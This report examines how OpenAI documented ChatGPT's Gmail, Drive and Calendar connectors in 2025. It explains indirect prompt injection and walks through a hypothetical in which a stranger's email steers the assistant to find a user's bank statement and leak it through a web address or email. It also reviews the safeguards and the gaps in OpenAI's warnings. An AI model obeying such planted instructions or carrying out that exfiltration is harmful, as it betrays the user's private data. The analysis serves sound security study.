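# OpenAI's launch documentation for the ChatGPT Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors in 2025

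## How the connectors worked and how a hidden instruction could misuse them

A connector lets ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, read a user's account in another service and sometimes act on it. In June 2025 OpenAI made connectors for Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar available in deep research, a ChatGPT mode that spends minutes reading many sources and then writes a report with citations. In August 2025 it let ChatGPT consult a connected Gmail or Calendar account in ordinary chat without the user selecting it. OpenAI renamed connectors "apps" in December 2025 and has listed apps inside "plugins" since July 2026.

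Gmail, Drive and Calendar accounts hold both private material and text written by strangers. A language model that reads both can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user. Researchers had demonstrated this danger two years before the launch, so the open question is what OpenAI told users and administrators about it, and when.

### From sign-in to answer

OpenAI's help article *Connectors in ChatGPT*, preserved on a mirror site as it stood on 6 December 2025, describes how a user connects a service. The user picks the service in ChatGPT's settings, clicks to connect, signs in on the service's own login page, grants permission and reviews what ChatGPT can read. Google accounts connect through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another company without sharing the password.

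Google describes the sequence in its developer documentation. The application sends the user's browser to Google, which checks the login and asks the user to approve the permissions the application requests. If the user agrees, Google returns a code, and the application exchanges it for an access token, a string that it attaches to later requests as proof of permission. The token expires after a limited time, but the application can also obtain a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens, so a single consent can cover many later conversations.

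Each access token carries one or more scopes, which set what its holder may do. A token for Calendar, for example, does not give access to Contacts. For Gmail, Google offers a read-only scope, which lets an application view messages and settings, and a broader scope, gmail.modify, which also lets it compose and send mail, giving it another way to move data out of the account. A copy of OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Chinese version of its FAQ on Google data, from 24 August 2026 lists gmail.modify for Gmail, a scope for calendar events, and both read-only and full scopes for Drive. That list does not show which scopes ChatGPT requested in June 2025.

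Once ChatGPT has the token, it turns the user's question into a search query, sends the query to the service and gets matching text back. In OpenAI's example in the December 2025 copy, a user asks where in the code they handled file uploads, and ChatGPT might send the query "file upload handler backend" to GitHub, a code-hosting service, followed by a few variants. The returned text goes into the model's context, the running sequence from which the model computes its answer.

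How much text ChatGPT takes in, and when, depends on the mode. In chat, it does quick look-ups. Under automatic use, the August 2025 setting for Gmail, Calendar and Contacts, it does so whenever those accounts seem relevant to the question. Deep research runs many queries across connected accounts and the open web, so private mail and strangers' web pages share a session. A synced connector copies and indexes content in advance. In December 2025 OpenAI offered syncing for Drive but not for Gmail or Calendar. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT synced connectors*, in a copy from 7 December 2025, a large organisation's first sync could take a few days, later changes arrived within minutes, and ChatGPT was designed to show each person only files they could already open. Users and companies can also build custom connectors with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models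 to tools.

### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

A model receives OpenAI's rules, the user's request and the body of an email as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing* (2026) notes that these sources deserve different levels of trust, yet the same layers process all of them, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Training can make a model favour its user's words, but it cannot create that boundary.

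Prompt injection exploits this gap. An outsider writes text that a model reads as content but obeys as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in an email, file, invite or web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing's chat assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and listed data theft among the attack's uses.

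Training the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text is problematic because that text may legitimately contain instructions, such as a notice telling the user to enter a code from their inbox (*RAISED*, 2026). A user who asks ChatGPT to follow the steps in a colleague's email wants it to act on instructions in retrieved text, which is also what an attacker wants. The model has to work out which instructions serve the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem and most current methods as best-effort heuristics.

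### The three conditions for theft

A successful injection does not always lead to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. A planted sentence might only spoil a summary. Twelve days after the connectors launched, the developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, set out the conditions for theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that an attacker can easily steal data when an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and an outbound route, which is any way for data to leave the session. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison observes that vendors usually repaired such flaws by closing the outbound route.

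Connectors are designed to give ChatGPT access to a user's private data, and that access has grown. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that since 28 August 2026 a user can connect several Google accounts and query them in one conversation.

The ways data can get out are harder to see. An assistant that can send email has an obvious one, but requesting a web page can also send data out, because the site's server receives the full address and commonly logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can induce a model to request an address on the attacker's site with a private detail added to the end. This can happen in the background when ChatGPT loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice. Some data also leaves in normal operation. In the December 2025 copy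 of its connectors article, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could use information from connectors when it wrote web search queries.

That leaves text from outsiders, which can enter all three Google services. Gmail is the simplest case, because anyone who knows an email address can write to it.

Other people can share files into a Drive account, even though it looks more private. Google's *Mark or unmark spam in Drive* describes classifiers that move files they rate as very likely to be unwanted into a spam folder, and a way to report any that still appear under "Shared with me". For work and school accounts, Google also checks files from outside the organisation for phishing and malware. A document whose only hostile content is a sentence addressed to an AI assistant contains no malware to detect. Anyone with editing rights to a shared folder can also add text.

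Whether a stranger can put text on a user's calendar depends on a setting. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, users can accept invitations "From everyone", only from known senders, or only after replying by email. Under "From everyone", a stranger's invitation is added to the calendar automatically, along with its description. Brown University moved its users off that default after a rise in calendar phishing. Grossi (2026) explains in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* that fake events often came without an email or got past the university's mail filters. The stricter setting mostly moves the problem to the inbox, which ChatGPT may also read, because Google then sends the stranger's invitation as an email.

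Within months, researchers built working attacks on these weaknesses, including ShadowLeak, which used deep research's access to Gmail, and AgentFlayer, which used a document containing hidden instructions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Maria, who runs a small firm, connected Gmail to ChatGPT a few weeks ago and now asks for a summary of today's mail. Overnight, a stranger sent her an email that looks like routine business correspondence but also instructs ChatGPT to find her bank statement and send its details to an outside address. The steps below show where a defence can act. OpenAI and others described these safeguards at various dates up to December 2026, so some may not have protected Maria in June 2025.

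1. The message arrives. Gmail's spam filter could catch it, though a message written to resemble ordinary business mail gives the filter little to work on.

2. Maria makes her request. Her own settings are the safeguard at this point. Carnegie Mellon University advises its users to enable connectors only when a task needs them and to deselect automatic use. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) recommends specific requests over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Maria's request is already specific, and it still requires ChatGPT to read every message of the day, including the stranger's.

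3. ChatGPT searches the mailbox and places the messages in the model's context. OpenAI runs automated monitors that try to identify and block injections. How well can software do this? *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested the question on 4,200 email scenarios, built in pairs that shared the same professional text and differed in one clause. In one member of each pair, that clause claimed an authorisation that the user had never given. The detector Prompt Guard gave the manipulative version the higher score in about 43 of 100 random pairings, where coin flips would manage 50. OpenAI's own monitors may do better, but in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) the company concedes that filtering inputs amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

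4. The model computes its next step, with the stranger's instruction sitting beside Maria's request. Safety training is the safeguard here, and OpenAI credits it with defeating most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of. In the same post it reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. That email succeeded in half of test runs when the user asked for deep research on the day's mail.

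5. If training fails, ChatGPT searches the mailbox again, now for the bank statement. Maria's token permits this, because it covers all her messages. A narrower scope could prevent it: Google has one that exposes only labels and headers, but it would make the summary impossible. An approval prompt could also stop the search. By 23 October 2026, the settings in OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* included "Always ask". Maria would have to notice that a request to read mail, which she expects, was one request too many.

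6. ChatGPT tries to send the details out. If the route is an email, a confirmation prompt gives Maria the chance to refuse. If it is a web address, OpenAI's link check compares the exact address with an index of pages already public on the web, compiled without access to anyone's conversations. An address built around Maria's bank details should not appear there, so ChatGPT must try another site or show her a warning. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in 2026, limits outbound requests more drastically. In OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company acknowledges that the setting does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads.

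7. Maria reads her summary, which need not mention any of this. She opened no attachment and clicked no link, which makes the attack zero-click: it required nothing from her beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Logs may let an administrator reconstruct the theft later, but they cannot undo it.

The safeguards at steps 3 and 4 are probabilistic, since they depend on a model classifying or resisting text that an attacker can keep rewording. The link check at step 6 follows a firmer rule, but it covers only data that leaves inside a web address. Some attacks also no longer need Maria's morning request. A copy of OpenAI's Google FAQ from 23 November 2026 describes tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Users can restrict these tasks by sender or subject, but without a sender restriction, the stranger's email starts the session by itself.

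### Where OpenAI put its warnings, and how to date them

OpenAI writes about these risks in four main kinds of document, for different readers. Release notes are short, dated entries that announce changes to people who follow new features. Help articles explain how to use something, usually to people who already have the feature and have a question about it. Admin guidance consists of help articles and white papers for people who manage ChatGPT Business (called Team until August 2025), Enterprise and Edu workspaces. For example, *Admin Controls, Security, and Compliance in apps (Enterprise, Edu, and Business)* covers access by role, token storage and logging. System cards report the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or major feature, and their readers are mostly researchers, journalists and security staff. Someone connecting a personal Gmail account has little reason to open admin guidance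 or a system card, so a warning that appears only there will probably not reach them.

Release notes are the easiest to date. Devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025), a third-party copy made by 8 July 2025, preserves the 4 June entry that announced the connectors. Help articles are much harder to date because OpenAI overwrites them without a public log of changes and marks them only with labels such as "Updated: yesterday", which help only if someone recorded the day of the copy. The article titled "Connectors in ChatGPT" in December 2025 had become "Connected apps in ChatGPT", with new text, by October 2026. By 5 September 2026, the old address of the article on synced connectors led to a different article, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

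Past wording therefore has to come from dated copies, some of which are on unaffiliated mirror sites whose operators could have cut or altered the text. A copy also shows only what was on the page that day, so a December 2025 copy may include a warning that OpenAI added after launch, or lack one that OpenAI had deleted.

Even versions of the Google FAQ dated four days apart conflict. In the Chinese version from 24 August 2026, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might make an indexed copy of a connected Google app's content. In the English version from 28 August, OpenAI wrote that an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal synced index. A late translation is a more likely explanation than a change in OpenAI's practice, because the Chinese text still described changes due on 15 June 2026 as upcoming. Neither statement appears in the English version from 23 November.

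## June to August 2025: what the launch pages said and left out

OpenAI announced the Google connectors in its release notes and put the details of data handling in a help article, a FAQ and a page for administrators. The release notes are still on its site. A reader would be more likely to look for a warning in the longer pages, but only fragments of those survive from the summer of 2025.

### The release notes

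An October 2026 copy of OpenAI's general release notes has eight entries about connectors dated between 4 June and 13 August 2025. None of them uses the term "prompt injection", mentions data theft, or warns in plainer language that an email or shared file might contain instructions written by a stranger.

OpenAI's first connectors linked deep research to GitHub on 8 May, to Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive on 12 May and to Dropbox on 15 May. On 4 June OpenAI widened the list to eleven services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, so deep research could now read mailboxes as well as code and stored files.

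Team, Enterprise and Edu customers could use the connectors anywhere. Subscribers to Plus and Pro, the paid plans for individuals, could use them only outside Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA). OpenAI's entry listed deep research's ability to combine internal and web sources as a feature, but did not mention the risk. A session that combines them meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

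A second entry on 4 June announced custom connectors for Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu, for use in deep research only. On the three workspace plans, only administrators could build them, and a connector that an administrator published appeared in every member's list. The entry linked to instructions for building a connector but gave no advice on whose servers to trust.

The 24 June entry brought Google Drive from deep research into ordinary chat for Pro subscribers outside the same excluded regions. Drive was available in both synced and unsynced forms, alongside Dropbox, Box, SharePoint and the business version of OneDrive. The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT connectors for Google Drive, Dropbox, SharePoint and Box now available* (2025) listed the steps: open a new chat, click Tools, choose to search connectors, select one or more sources, then ask the question. So in June, users had to select a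 service from a menu before ordinary chat could use their private files from it. On 24 July OpenAI added Canva, Notion, HubSpot and custom connectors to chat for Pro subscribers.

OpenAI extended chat search again on 11 August. Plus subscribers got seven services, including Dropbox, Notion and Microsoft Teams, and Pro subscribers got Teams and GitHub. That day's entry contains the only statement about workspace defaults in the series. OpenAI wrote that connectors were still in beta and were off by default for Enterprise and Edu until an administrator enabled them.

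### Automatic use

OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, on 7 August 2025 with a livestream that showed ChatGPT going through a user's Google data. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar* predicted that privacy questions would follow. On 12 August, OpenAI announced in a release note that it was bringing Gmail, Calendar and Contacts to ordinary chat, for Pro subscribers that week and for the other paid plans afterwards. Plus subscribers got access the next day. OpenAI wrote that once a user had enabled these services, ChatGPT would refer to them automatically "when relevant", without the user having to select them each time.

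Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT-5 Now Connects To Gmail, Calendar, And Contacts* noted that users still had to turn on access to the Google apps by hand. After that, ChatGPT opened the mailbox whenever the model estimated that it was relevant, without the user choosing when.

This reduced the exposure in one way and increased it in another. A look-up in chat returns only text that matches a query, so a stranger's email has to resemble what the user is asking about before it reaches the model. Deep research on a day's mail reads everything, which makes an attack easier. But under automatic use, any question could trigger a look-up, including one the user did not think of as being about email. If Maria, the business owner in the earlier example, asked whether she was free on Thursday evening, the look-up might bring in an invitation that a stranger had put on her calendar, without her clicking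 anything to start it.

OpenAI kept the older arrangement for deep research. According to the 12 August entry, users still had to enable each connector there separately and select it again for every new request. The entry gave no reason for treating the two modes differently. OpenAI may have intended manual selection as a safeguard, or only as a way to keep long, expensive searches focused.

In the entry, OpenAI explained how to enable the connectors but not how to stop automatic use while keeping the connection. By December 2025, users could do this by deselecting a setting called "Use automatically in chat", according to a mirror copy of the help article. OpenAI also wrote that people who had already enabled Gmail or Calendar for deep research could now use them in chat. Someone who had connected Gmail in June to write an occasional report could not tell from this whether automatic use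 would begin at once or only after another click.

On 11 August OpenAI wrote that connectors on Plus and Pro were unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, but on 12 and 13 August it wrote that the Google connectors were going to Pro and Plus users "globally". Either the Google connectors were exempt from the regional limits or OpenAI used "globally" loosely.

### Whether the entries have changed since

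OpenAI could have rewritten these entries before October 2026, so copies from 2025 help establish the original wording. Devicebase had copied the 4 June entry by July 2025, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Go* (2025) preserves the 12 and 13 August entries as they stood by November 2025. All three copies match the official entries except that they lack a line inviting the reader to learn more about connectors. Devicebase probably dropped that line, since it also left out the equivalent line after an unrelated entry on a low-cost subscription plan. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* printed most of the 12 August text during the rollout, and that text also contains no warning.

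The evidence for the other dates is weaker. Neowin's *ChatGPT now integrates with Google Apps, Microsoft Teams, Dropbox, and more* reproduced the 11 August list of services by plan that same week. The Tech Outlook confirms the June extension to Pro without quoting the entry. OpenAI also appears to leave old entries unchanged, since in October 2026 they still used the names "connectors" and "Team", which the company had long since dropped. The text for 4 June and for 12 and 13 August therefore already lacked a warning in 2025, and the text for 24 June and 11 August very probably did too.

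That finding covers only the general release notes. OpenAI keeps separate logs for organisational customers, the *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* and the *ChatGPT Business release notes*, where administrators might have read different descriptions of the same launches.

### What OpenAI told the press in June

Reporters who covered the 4 June launch quoted or paraphrased OpenAI's announcement, and nearly all of them repeated its assurance that ChatGPT would respect an organisation's existing permissions. ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings and connect to tools* quoted the company as promising to do this "on the user level". OpenAI's post on X, which ForkLog (2025) reproduced, made the same point in its first sentence. SiliconANGLE (2025) explained that users could get answers only from documents they were allowed to open. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Business Features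 Now Include Gmail/Outlook Connectors* also repeated the assurance. Salesforce Ben raised the question of security and answered it with a statement from Nate Gonzalez, a product leader at OpenAI, that the company respected all existing user permissions.

A company that connects its file store to ChatGPT has reason to fear that a junior employee will ask about pay and get an answer from the payroll spreadsheet. OpenAI's promise about permissions addresses this, because if ChatGPT searches with that employee's own access, it cannot open the spreadsheet. The promise does not prevent prompt injection, where the attacker needs only the user's own access. In Maria's case, the stranger's email makes ChatGPT look for a bank statement that Maria herself is allowed to open, so the attack could have succeeded even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

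The announcement also covered training on connector data, which depended on the user's plan. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it would not train on data that connectors drew from Team, Enterprise and Edu workspaces, but could train on data from Plus and Pro accounts unless the subscriber turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Thurrott (2025) added that this setting was on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. ITdaily's *ChatGPT gets new connectors for Google Drive, Dropbox, and SharePoint* quoted OpenAI's promise not to train on connector data in a form that, read alone, would seem to cover all users.

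Press accounts show which subjects reached the public, but they are an imperfect substitute for the announcement itself. For example, ITPro reported that Plus subscribers could build custom connectors, while OpenAI's release note for the same day leaves Plus out. ITPro, Thurrott, The Tech Outlook and BetaNews all wrote about availability, and several of them covered permissions, training or memory, but none covered prompt injection. Some commentators had other concerns from the start. According to the Marketing AI Institute, its founder Paul Roetzer saw serious governance concerns in the feature. OpenAI reported 3 million paying business users at the time.

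### The help article

The 4 June entry and both August entries on the Google services end with a link to OpenAI's help pages on connectors. If the release notes were too short for a warning, the help article *Connectors in ChatGPT* was the natural place for one. The article's fullest surviving version from 2025 is the mirror copy of 6 December, made almost four months after automatic use began.

Some sentences in the December copy date from June. On 4 June Thurrott quoted OpenAI's statement that deep research could read, reason over and cite internal sources "alongside the web", which is also in the December copy. On 25 June, still in the first month of the launch, The Tech Outlook described the connectors in phrases that appear almost word for word in the December copy. One of these passages said that if memory was on, ChatGPT might remember relevant information it had found through a connector.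 Memory is the feature that keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT could use memories to shape the queries it sends to outside search companies. By late June, users could learn from one OpenAI page that facts from their connected accounts might enter memory, and from another that memories might enter web searches. If ChatGPT remembered from Maria's mail that she was negotiating with a supplier, a later web search about prices could include the supplier's name. No earlier copy shows whether OpenAI's December statement about data passing directly from a connector into a search query was already there in the summer.

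OpenAI also described data moving in the other direction, with ChatGPT adding details from memory to make its queries to a connected service more precise. In OpenAI's example, a user whose memories include work on a code repository called acme-uploader asks about file uploads, and ChatGPT might include the repository's name in its query to GitHub. All of these flows are normal operation, and the data goes to a search company or a service that the user already trusts with data. An attacker gains nothing from them directly. These descriptions show that OpenAI was willing to explain in some detail how data leaves a session, as long as no attacker was involved.

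The December copy has a long list of questions and answers on topics such as rate limits, voice mode, file types, training, and why the Contacts connector might switch itself off. Nothing in it concerns prompt injection, hostile emails or theft. The mirror's operator had no obvious reason to remove a security warning and leave the note about voice mode. It is also unlikely that the summer version had a warning that OpenAI later removed, because researchers had published attacks on the connectors by September, which made such a warning more relevant. The article that users reached from the August release notes probably had no warning, although only an official or archived copy from those weeks would prove it.

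### Defaults

In 2025, "on by default" could mean that a workspace made a connector available to its members, that a person's account was connected, or that ChatGPT used a connected account without a further request. Connecting an account always required a sign-in by that person or, for some synced connectors, a decision by an administrator.

OpenAI set different defaults for large and small organisations. Enterprise and Edu workspaces started with connectors off, as the 11 August entry shows. Varonis' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connectors* (2025), a data-security company's article last updated on 29 August, reports the same default and dates the end of the beta to 28 August. According to the December mirror copy, connectors were on by default for the smaller Business plan. They were probably on by default in the summer too, when the plan was still called Team, because OpenAI named only Enterprise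 and Edu as exceptions on 11 August. Individual subscribers had no administrator to decide for them.

Customers on the plans with the most cautious default were also the most likely to have security staff. A large company or university had someone who could ask about prompt injection before turning the connectors on. Plus subscribers and small Team workspaces were less likely to have such a person, and they were shown a "Connect" button.

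From August, the Google services were the exception because connecting them also let ChatGPT use them automatically in chat. OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025), posted on 25 September, announced that ChatGPT could now choose the most suitable connector for a question, so users no longer had to turn on individual connectors in every new chat. OpenAI had over 5 million business users by then. The post repeats the assurances on permissions, encryption and training and suggests using ChatGPT to summarise important emails, but it does not warn about what those emails might contain.

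On the same day, OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares a daily briefing for Pro subscribers. Pulse could read Gmail and Calendar in the background, but according to the December mirror copy this setting was off by default. OpenAI evidently saw a difference between reading mail to answer a question and reading it unasked. The difference is smaller when considering the risk from planted instructions, since in both cases the user has not selected the mailbox for the task.

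### The FAQ on Google data

The earliest copies of OpenAI's FAQ on Google data are from August 2026, so the FAQ is only weak evidence for the 2025 text. However, what it says about training contradicts one of the 2025 pages.

In the December 2025 mirror copy of the help article, OpenAI told Free, Plus and Pro users that it might train on information from connectors if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" was on. In the 23 November 2026 version of the Google FAQ, OpenAI wrote that it does not train its generalised models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, even when that setting is on. The two pages don't show whether the policy changed between those dates or the help article stated a general rule to which Google data was already an exception.

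The newer promise still allows OpenAI to train on conversations that users submit as feedback, Google data that they paste or upload by hand, and Google data that ChatGPT includes in its responses. The last exception is broad and covers a summary of the day's mail. If Maria leaves the setting on, the promise protects the emails themselves but not the summary. Turning the setting off excludes the summary from training too.

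The FAQ explains permissions in more detail than the launch entries. In a managed workspace, ChatGPT can act on a Google account only if the user authorises the connection, the company's Google administrator approves the scopes, and its ChatGPT administrator leaves the action enabled. Disconnecting the account stops future access but does not delete existing chats or saved memories, which the user has to remove separately. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties.

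These controls all limit what ChatGPT can access, but not whose instructions it follows once it has the text. In its closest thing to a warning, the FAQ advises users to enable a Google app only if they are comfortable with ChatGPT using data that may be sensitive. Readers would take this to be about whether they trust OpenAI, and it doesn't mention that the risk might come from the sender of an email.

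### The page for administrators

The help article referred security questions to a separate page on admin controls, security and compliance. The earliest copy of that page is a mirror from April 2026. It includes a short passage on prompt injection, in which OpenAI says it uses testing, monitoring and layered safeguards against it. It is unclear whether administrators could read that passage in the summer of 2025.

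The warning in the April copy refers to conversations that use "apps", so someone at OpenAI wrote or edited it after the name changed on 17 December 2025. The old name still appears beside the new one elsewhere on the page, so the editors seem to have updated names in older text as they found them. The warning could therefore be new, or it could be an older paragraph with one word replaced.

The best outside source from the time is an August 2025 article by Varonis, which lists the protections that OpenAI gave administrators: connectors off by default, encryption, no training on connector data, and answers limited to what each user could already open. It also mentions that finer controls by role were still to come, which suggests that Varonis read OpenAI's material closely. The list includes no safeguard against prompt injection, but that may not mean OpenAI's material mentioned none. Varonis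 also left injection out of the five risks it named, which included unauthorised access, insider threats and the number of connectors. The company sells software that finds excessive file permissions, so it could easily have passed over a sentence about a danger that its product does not address.

No known copy from 2025 settles whether OpenAI's admin page mentioned prompt injection that year, and other pages do not help much. OpenAI Academy's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools* (2025), a guide for workspace owners, first appeared on 10 July 2025 but was last updated on 17 September 2026, so its current text is not evidence of what the original said. Unlike the launch pages, Carnegie Mellon University's guidance gives prompt injection and data leakage as the reasons to limit connectors, but it is undated and may draw on OpenAI's admin guidance or on general knowledge.

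### The case for the pages as written

There is a reasonable defence for leaving these risks off the launch pages. Release notes list changes, and readers don't expect them to describe possible attacks on each feature. In the summer of 2025 the connectors could only read what the user could already see, so a planted instruction could not make ChatGPT delete a file or send a message from the victim's account. The feature was in beta, users had to opt in, and it was off by default for the largest customers. OpenAI had also publicly discussed the danger of prompt injection in its February 2025 system card for deep research.

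OpenAI used the same log for cautions, which weakens the argument from the changelog. A sentence about strangers' emails would have fitted the format. Three days after the connectors entry, OpenAI warned that an update to voice mode could reduce audio quality and sometimes produce sounds resembling advertisements or gibberish. On 10 June it listed the limitations of a new model, o3-pro, and directed readers to a system card for safety details. On 13 June it listed known faults in web search, and on 29 July it acknowledged that study mode could behave inconsistently. In the Business release notes for 2026, OpenAI even gave a caution about data, advising users of a recording feature to keep secrets out of their recordings.

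The connector entries had no security warning, and neither did the page they linked to, at least by December. Most of OpenAI's 2025 cautions concern faults that users would notice and complain about. A security warning is different, and a link to a fuller page may be the better way to give it, as in the o3-pro entry. That would justify leaving the warning out of the connector entries if the linked page had included it.

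Read-only access is a better argument, though the evidence for it is indirect. The summer's entries describe searching, citing and referring to content, but never sending mail or changing an event. No copy from those months lists the scopes that ChatGPT requested from Google. If they were all read-only, that would rule out the most obvious way to send data out, an email from the victim's own account. Web requests would still be possible, and deep research was designed to combine private sources with the open web. Limiting ChatGPT to the user's own permissions does not help here either, as Maria's case shows.

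The beta label tells people to expect flaws, but few would take it to mean that a stranger could steer the product. Opting in is a safeguard for users who understand what they are agreeing to. From these pages, they could learn about permissions, training and memory before connecting Gmail, but not about prompt injection. The connection screen may have included a warning, but none of the launch pages records the screen's wording.

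The last argument, that OpenAI had published the risk elsewhere, is correct. OpenAI warned about prompt injection in the deep research system card before the launch and in its developer mode warnings soon after the summer. The pages written for people about to connect a mailbox left it out. It is therefore hard to argue that OpenAI concealed the risk. It is much easier to argue that OpenAI put its warnings in the wrong place, because it could have linked to the description it had already published.

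The table shows which subjects each document covers. "None" means the text does not mention the subject, and "unknown" means the surviving quotations are not enough to tell.

| Document | Copy | Permissions | Training | Memory | Web searches built from connector data | Defaults | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release note, 4 June 2025 | Official, October 2026; matches devicebase, July 2025 | None | None | None | None; lists combined internal and web sources as a feature | None | None |
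| Release note, 24 June 2025 | Official, October 2026 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Release note, 11 August 2025 | Official, October 2026 | None | None | None | None | Beta; off for Enterprise and Edu | None |
| Release notes, 12 and 13 August 2025 | Official, October 2026; match devicebase, November 2025 | None | None | None | None | Automatic use in chat once connected | None |
| Announcement, 4 June 2025 | Quotations in the press | Existing user permissions apply | Not for workspace plans; possible for Plus and Pro | Unknown | Unknown | Administrators choose connectors | Unknown |
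| Help article | Mirror, December 2025; parts confirmed for June | User grants access at sign-in | By plan, as in June | May keep connector data | Yes | On for Business; automatic use can be turned off | None |
| Post on team tools, 25 September 2025 | Official | Existing permissions apply | Not for business plans by default | None for connectors | None | Off for Enterprise and Edu | None |
| Google data FAQ | Official, November 2026; 2025 text unknown | Account, scopes and enabled actions | Not on direct Google data, with exceptions | May use eligible data | None | None by plan | None |
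| Admin article | Mirror, April 2026; 2025 text unknown | Existing permissions apply | Not for workspace plans | None | None | Off for Enterprise and Edu | Yes in April 2026; unknown for 2025 |

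## February to September 2025: the warnings OpenAI published for other features

More than three months before it connected Gmail to ChatGPT, OpenAI described how attackers could use prompt injection to steal private data. In the months after that launch, it published more specific warnings, but these were for developer tools and for an agent that could operate websites.

### The deep research system card

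OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* is dated 25 February 2025, when deep research could read web pages, images, PDFs and any files the user supplied, but not connected accounts. It describes two kinds of harm from prompt injection. The first is an inaccurate answer, such as a recommendation to buy the wrong product. The second is exfiltration. For example, a programmer might ask a question about code and leave an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, in the conversation. An attacker could then try to get the model or the user to make a network request that contains the key.

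OpenAI's first defence was to train the model on new safety data meant to make it less likely to obey planted instructions. It also restricted the system around the model, so that a successful injection would be less likely to end in theft. OpenAI wrote that it did not allow deep research "to navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", so the model could not put the key into a web address. Deep research's Python tool also had no internet access.

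OpenAI's claim about URLs is a single sentence that does not define "arbitrary". Deep research has to open pages that nobody listed in advance, so the rule presumably depended on where an address came from, such as a search result or a page the model had already read. It is also unclear whether "construct" covered links that the model writes into its report for the user to click, although OpenAI's own example allowed for a request from the user.

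To test the training, OpenAI ran five attacks against the model before and after adding its safeguards. Three were meant to make the model answer "hacked", "access granted" or a random location, one to make it advertise a website, and one to make it do an irrelevant translation. OpenAI tried each attack about 200 times in text and 27 to 39 times in a multimodal version. Before the safeguards, the text attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of attempts and the multimodal ones in 5% to 19%. Afterwards, one of 985 text attempts and one of 181 multimodal attempts succeeded.

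These scores are good, but the test was narrow. All five attacks were designed to change the model's answer rather than steal data, so the results don't directly measure protection against exfiltration. OpenAI published no test of the URL restriction. The attacks also look fairly weak, since the model resisted at least 96% of the text versions of each before any safeguards were applied. The multimodal samples are small, so even no successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of around 8%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its test set and wrote that some risk remained.

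OpenAI also asked outside testers to try prompt injections. It reported how they got past some of the model's refusals with role-playing and disguised wording, but gave no separate findings on injection. The card's privacy section is about people a user might look up, whose details deep research could gather from across the web. The user's own private data comes up only in the API key example.

### The first connectors, in May

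OpenAI added the first connectors to deep research about ten weeks after it published the system card. According to the release notes for GitHub, for SharePoint and OneDrive, and for Dropbox, Team customers got each connector worldwide, Plus and Pro subscribers got it gradually outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and Enterprise customers had to wait. Each entry ends by pointing to a help article on connecting the service, but none links to the system card.

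The connectors expanded the private material an attacker might reach. In February, a session's private material was whatever the user had typed, pasted or uploaded. From May, it could also include anything the model's searches retrieved from a connected code repository or file store. Gmail increased the risk in June because strangers can put text in a user's mailbox by sending an email.

OpenAI did not update the card to reflect this. In a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's web edition, the passage on prompt injection has the same wording as in February 2025. It still lists the conversation and the internet as the places deep research reads from, and still includes the URL claim. Probably because of a conversion error, an unrelated table about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement has replaced the one that paired each risk with its safeguards, including the URL restriction.

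Anyone who consulted the card in June 2025 to judge the Gmail connector was reading about a product that could not access a user's email. Leaving the card unchanged is still defensible, because it documents a launch.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI wrote directly about the risk to connected accounts on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI tool that clicked and typed on websites, and it worked on its own virtual computer. It could read Gmail and other services through connectors, but to act on those sites it needed the user to log in through its browser.

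In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI explained that a malicious prompt hidden in a web page could trick the agent into "sharing private data from a connector with the attacker". It told users to consider what information they gave the agent and to reduce their exposure, for example by disabling connectors a task did not need. It also wrote that the agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and more users. Earlier in the same post, OpenAI had suggested using connectors to summarise the day's inbox, which is what Maria asked for.

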